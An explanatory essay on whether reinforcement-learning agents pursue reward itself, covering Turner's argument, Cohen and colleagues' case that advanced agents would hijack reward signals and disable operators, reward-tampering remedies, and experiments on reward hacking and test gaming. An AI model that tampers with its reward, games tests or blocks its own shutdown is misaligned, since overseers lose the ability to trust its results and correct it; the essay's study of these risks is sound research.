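A reward signal can train an agent without becoming the agent's goal. Someone who learned to cook because her parents praised her may now cook for the praise, for the food or out of habit. The reward hypothesis doesn't predict which of these motives will result. But textbooks describe reinforcement-learning agents as maximising reward, and some AI safety researchers took this to mean that a highly capable agent would try to seize control of its own reward. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that this conclusion does not follow, because reward is not what a trained agent optimises.

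### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, the task is eating pizza, and a reward optimiser would choose the reward over the pizza if it could have only one. The definition depends only on what the agent chooses, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

The argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, where reward affects the agent only through updates that make the computations behind an action more or less likely in similar situations. The agent does not need to observe or predict reward.

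Turner's next premise is that an update mostly strengthens computations that took place. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing the rubbish, the bin and the movement of its arm, so the update strengthens the link between seeing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that pressing the button would change its network. But no past update has connected that fact to the robot's choices, so knowing it gives the robot no reason to press the button.

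Turner concludes that trained agents will not come to value reward mainly for its own sake. He also concludes that designers usually misread reward functions by treating the numbers as measures of how good each outcome is. He thinks the numbers are better understood as a schedule for building certain behaviour. Reward shaping supports this view, since a designer may give a bonus for each step towards a goal without caring about the steps themselves.

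Neither conclusion contradicts the reward hypothesis. Even if a reward function ranks every policy exactly as the designer does, a learner trained on it may end up with some other goal.

### Exploration and selection

One objection relies on theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms eventually find an optimal policy. If pressing the button earns the most reward, these algorithms will end up pressing it. Turner replies that the guarantees depend on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action. An agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself. The objection's reasoning would also imply that a person must cross the world for an extremely rewarding drug she had never taken.

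Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for putting away rubbish and would get 10 for pressing its own button, but when it starts exploring, it presses the button on only one step in a million. Over 10,000 steps, it has about a 1 per cent chance of pressing the button at all. A policy-gradient update uses only rewards that the robot received, so in the other 99 per cent of cases the reward of 10 has no influence on the policy.

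If the robot does press the button, the large reward makes it more likely to do so again, much as rats keep working for electrical stimulation once they have found it. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. He expects that by then an agent that cares about tidying will avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the agent into one that leaves rubbish on the floor. This is plausible for an agent that already has a stable goal and plans for the future, but it offers no protection if the agent acts from habit.

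A different objection is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, and so should select agents that want it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training equally favours seeking reward, the object or red things. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their overriding aim. These examples show that selection for reward need not produce a desire for reward, but they don't show that such a desire is unlikely.

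Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. He had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so the first updates could not strengthen thoughts about reward. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. A model may therefore already reason about its score, and an update can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

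### Replies from reinforcement-learning researchers

Some researchers reply that the field never made the mistake. When they say the agent's job is to maximise reward, they are describing a division of labour in which one task is to design a reward function that encourages the right behaviour and another is to design an algorithm that finds policies with a high return. This division is sensible because specifying what counts as success is easier than specifying how to achieve it, and it implies nothing about what a trained agent pursues. Similarly, when psychologists write that animals seek rewards, they often mean things that animals value, such as food, so the statement is close to true by definition.

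Before Turner, Steven Byrnes had remarked that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if reinforcement learning agents make plans to maximise future reward. Turner agrees that they talk this way but suspects that many of them believe it. He says that even after completing a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, he still believed that agents aim at reward.

*Two notions of a goal* offers a way to separate the two claims. A goal can be a success metric, which a training process uses to improve an agent, or a target state, which the agent acts to bring about. If training stops when engineers deploy the agent, only the pursuit of the target state continues. People keep learning as they act, so both processes happen at once in them, which may be why the two notions are easy to confuse.

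The type of algorithm also matters. Some agents learn a model that predicts reward and choose the plan with the highest predicted total. Reward seems to be the target of such an agent, because its designer built it to compare plans that way. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise reward, but doubts that training leads real systems towards it.

Even for a planning agent, the conclusion depends on how its model predicts reward. A model that predicts reward whenever rubbish enters the bin fits the robot's training data as well as one that predicts reward whenever someone presses the button. With the first model, the robot will plan to tidy, and with the second, it will plan to get the button pressed.

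### Two explanations of the same reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would notice this ambiguity and act on it. They consider an agent that plans in an unknown environment and learns about its goal from what it observes, and they conclude that such an agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

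In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, from Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the idea with a thought experiment. A magic box always displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, or a proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera sees.

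The two numbers have always matched, so past experience cannot decide between the models. The agent can separate them by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera:

| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera has a clear view | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper with "1" covers the view | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The test refutes the distal model. No test can refute the proximal model, because the wiring ensures that the agent receives whatever the camera sees. An agent that wants to maximise reward should then keep a 1 in front of the camera. This problem arises because a physical process has to carry the box's report to the agent, and the agent can interfere with that process. The designer has not made the usual mistake of rewarding the wrong thing, since the box reports the state of the world perfectly.

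A designer could try to rule out the proximal model by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen points out that these examples would also fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera records unless someone has pressed the button. He thinks that adding more such exceptions might eventually make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to investigate this.

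The ambiguity is one form of the question of whether reward is a physical signal or what the signal stands for. To an engineer, the reward signal is the number the learner receives, even when that number is a mistake. Cohen and colleagues' agent has to work out whether to pursue the signal or what it stands for, and its only evidence comes through the signal.

### The six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

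| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of reward, at least as well as a person | It does well without asking where reward comes from |
| 2. It plans rationally and understands the value of information | Its designer makes it avoid unfamiliar actions |
| 3. It has no large bias towards the distal model | It knows only a narrow world, such as a chessboard |
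| 4. It can test the two models cheaply | It cares only about the next few rewards |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it can probably find a way to do it | Its designer seals it in a room with its operator |
| 6. It can beat a less capable opponent when winning is possible | It isn't advanced enough |

Whether testing the models is worthwhile depends on assumptions 2, 3 and 4 together. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step and must give up one step's reward to test the models. If the proximal model is true, the agent can then earn 1 on every later step, 0.4 more than before. With 1,000 steps left and a 1 per cent chance that the proximal model is true, the expected gain from testing is about 4, far more than the 0.6 it gives up. With only five steps left, the expected gain is 0.016, so testing isn't worthwhile. Nor is it worthwhile with 1,000 steps left if the agent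 gives the proximal model a one-in-a-billion chance.

This is why Cohen favours short horizons as a safeguard. An agent that cares only about the reward it gets before its operator leaves a sealed room has no reason to follow a plan that brings reward only afterwards. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It judges each action by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, and defers to a human mentor when every option looks bad.

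Under the last two assumptions, interference leads to disaster. Covering the camera would alarm the operators, who would switch the agent off, so a capable agent would first make sure that they couldn't. Even if it were already 99.9999 per cent certain of getting the maximum reward, it would have reason to use more resources to reach 99.99999 per cent, for example by building defences against comets. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the result as competition for resources such as energy, which could leave people unable to grow food. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Cohen and others, states the underlying point: "Reward hijacking is just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

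In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion without relying on interference with the signal. They accept that most reported cases of AI systems exploiting flawed objectives are benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective. But they argue that pursuing any fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough. Harmless failures in today's systems are therefore weak evidence against either argument. However, both arguments concern agents that pursue the given objective, and Turner doubts that training by reward produces such agents.

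### Where Turner and Cohen disagree

Turner's objection applies first to Assumption 1. If an agent isn't trying to get reward, it has no particular reason to form hypotheses about where reward comes from. Cohen gave only a 10 per cent chance that this assumption fails for at least 5 per cent of the very advanced agents he was considering, and described his figures as deliberately optimistic.

Cohen's main reply is an example in which an agent has to play a long series of unfamiliar video games, each 50 times. To do well, it must use its first attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, and then do that. Cohen thinks this amounts to deliberately maximising reward. Once an agent has learned that this strategy works in new games, he expects it to consider the strategy elsewhere and find that it works there too.

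The example is convincing for agents that receive feedback while they work and have to adapt to it. It is less convincing for language models as engineers usually train them. A program scores an answer after the model has finished, and the score changes the model's parameters without appearing in anything the model reads. Such a model could still infer that a score exists, but it could also learn to solve programming problems without treating the score as evidence about what it should want, just as a chess program can learn to win without representing why a win gets a reward of 1.

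Cohen's answer to the chess case is that the program believes with near certainty that reward comes from winning, so it has a large bias towards the distal model and Assumption 3 fails. He thinks that saying the program "just wants to win" describes the same thing. He was less sure of this assumption, giving a 25 per cent chance that it fails for at least 35 per cent of very advanced agents. He expects the bias to disappear in agents that work in the real world, because they need detailed models of computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

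The two descriptions predict different reactions to the piece of paper, so they are not quite equivalent. An agent that wants reward, and believes reward comes from the number on the box, will change what it pursues if it sees enough evidence against that belief. If the agent instead wants the number on the box to be high, it only learns something about the camera when it sees a reward of 1 while the box displays 0.6. Turner therefore rejects the idea, prior to all six assumptions, that the agent treats reward as information about its goal.

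Turner also cites people as evidence that training by reward needn't make an agent pursue reward, since they learn from reward and mostly don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward systems. Cohen replies that people are not pure reinforcement learners. He finds it unsurprising that they want things besides reward, because many of their desires are innate, such as sexual attraction, which begins before any experience that could have rewarded it. If he is right, people are a poor guide to an agent that gets all of its goals from reward. Language models don't get all of their goals from reward either, because they learn a great deal from human text before anyone rewards them.

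Cohen responds to the evolutionary example that evolution is slow and can only test people in situations that have occurred. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate a sperm bank in advance and correct any policy that failed to use it. This is a good reason to expect future training to produce policies that earn more reward in unusual situations. This argument applies much less to methods that learn only from answers a model has actually produced.

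### Tampering with the reward process

In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) ask when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward, which they define as improperly influencing the process that determines it. Tampering differs from gaming the reward function, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well without interfering with that process. The paper represents agents with causal diagrams, which show what an agent can influence and what it could gain.

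One kind of tampering changes the reward function. Suppose a robot's program gives it a reward of 1 for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin. Over five steps, it can collect five pieces, or it can rewrite the program to give itself 100 per step and collect no rubbish. If the robot chooses by comparing the rewards it would receive, it will rewrite the program, because that gives it 500 instead of 5.

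In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a remedy called current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent scores every possible future with the reward function it has now. If it rewrites the program, no rubbish ends up in the bin, so that future scores 0, while tidying scores 5. Turner expects ordinary training to have a similar result, because an agent that wants a tidy room would see that rewriting its reward leads to an untidy one. The drawback in both cases is that an agent that judges the future by its current standards may also resist when its designers want to correct them.

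The remedy does not stop an agent from tampering with the inputs to its reward function. If the function counts rubbish in a camera image, a photograph of a full bin gets a high score under the current function too. Cohen objects that Everitt and colleagues' solution to this second problem requires the agent to know its environment already, and nobody can write down a complete model of the real world. He also considers the first problem illusory for agents that plan with a model. If a designer gives such an agent a fixed reward function, the agent need not represent that function as something it could change.

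### How to tell what an agent wants

An agent that earns a lot of reward in training could be pursuing reward, pursuing something that goes along with reward, or repeating what worked before. Telling these apart requires a change that separates them. For the tidying robot, two changes would be enough:

| What drives the robot | Someone moves the bin | A button offers reward without tidying |
|---|---|---|
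| Habit | Goes to the old place | Ignores the button |
| Wanting rubbish in the bin | Goes to the new place | Ignores the button |
| Wanting reward | Goes to the new place | Presses the button |

The second test works only if the robot knows what the button does. Even then, a robot might press it as a means to something else, for example because it expects its owner to replace robots that score badly. Few experiments on language models include anything as clear as the button.

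Much of the relevant evidence concerns reward hacking, a term that covers two kinds of behaviour. A model might find an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Or it might try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the stored number. Turner argues that almost all observed cases are of the first kind. A model that writes the expected answers into its program might be pursuing reward, trying to make the tests pass, or repeating a trick that training strengthened.

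### Evidence from trained models

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of what models learn from reward hacking in its own training environments. When researchers changed the instructions but kept the reward the same, the models went on to behave differently in other situations. If training by reward produced only a desire for reward, the wording of the instructions should have mattered much less. One plausible explanation is that a model learns something about following instructions when it is rewarded for a trick it has permission to use, and something about breaking rules when the trick is forbidden. The result suggests that reward strengthens more than the rewarded action, which fits Turner's account, but it doesn't show whether any of the models wanted reward.

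Such changes in behaviour can also be misleading. Training a model on a narrow kind of misbehaviour sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide this behaviour so that it appears only in certain contexts. A model that seems to have learned better motives may therefore still act on the worse ones in some contexts, so researchers would need to test it in many.

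Turner himself helped run an experiment in which no misbehaviour earned reward. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner generated answers to programming problems under one prompt, removed every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the rest under a different prompt. The model then cheated more often, even on problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems. The dataset had only 146 examples, so Azarbal could check many by hand, and removed two or three cheating answers that an automated judge had missed.

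The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the answers. In an analysis that Azarbal added later, the model mentioned a test case in 50 per cent of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32 per cent, and noted in 20 per cent that one of the tests was wrong. Training on these examples could strengthen the model's focus on tests even though every final answer was honest. The model had no opportunity to learn that cheating earned reward, so the experiment is evidence against the view that its cheating was a learned strategy for getting reward. But the experiment can't show whether the model wanted the tests to pass or was only in the habit of thinking about them. Azarbal also describes the reverse procedure, in which researchers generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then reinforce them under a more permissive one, so that good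 behaviour carries over to a situation that allows bad behaviour.

Flawed scoring can shape behaviour precisely. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models explained decisions by citing the features behind them. One scoring program checked whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision but could not detect unnecessary ones. Models trained on its scores began to pad their explanations with extra features, in one case citing eight when three were enough, though their word counts stayed unremarkable. Training on an exact score instead raised performance on unfamiliar problems from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

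The padding exploited what the program could not detect. An update rule that strengthens whatever scores well could produce this padding in a model that knew nothing about the scorer, as well as in one that understood the scorer and wanted a high score, so the finding doesn't show whether the padding came from habit or from either kind of wanting. Another part of the experiment shows how much depends on the update. When the program rewarded only the final outcome, 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal, and the model's true score drifted down to 0.714.

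*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets a limit on what training records can show about what a model has learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Suppose the program accepts two different answers to a question, the first correct and the second a hack. If instead the first were the hack and the second were correct, the program would still accept both, so the training would be identical, down to every parameter and gradient. A monitor that relies only on the training record therefore cannot tell which answer is the hack, and the share of hacks can grow undetected as reward rises.

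The proof concerns whether answers are correct, not the motives behind them. Two models with different motives could have different parameters, which an engineer could in principle examine. But if wanting reward and wanting the task would lead to the same answers throughout training, the rewards alone can't distinguish the two motives. To tell them apart, someone has to put the model in a situation where they lead to different choices.

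METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one test seemed to be motivated mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent might investigate a scorer because it wants a high score, because it wants to know what the task requires, or because training has strengthened reasoning about scorers. A model's stated reasons don't settle its motive either. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating something it has read about AI systems, or treating reward as a means to another end.

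An older Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, comes closest to a test with a button. Researchers trained models on a series of tasks that the models could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave them the chance to change the code that computed their reward. The models did so in well under 1 per cent of trials. Turner takes this as support for his prediction, and it is evidence against the idea that training on gameable tasks readily produces an agent that will do anything for reward. It is weaker evidence that such agents never arise, because the models may not have noticed the opportunity, or other training may have taught them not to tamper.

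Turner has specified what would prove him wrong. A system would have to be trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that told it to maximise reward. When it could either get more reward or do the task, but not both, it would have to choose the reward in over 70 per cent of cases, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. Even then, he would want evidence that the system had not simply copied what people have written about misbehaving AI. One check would be to train another model without any text about AI and see whether it did the same.
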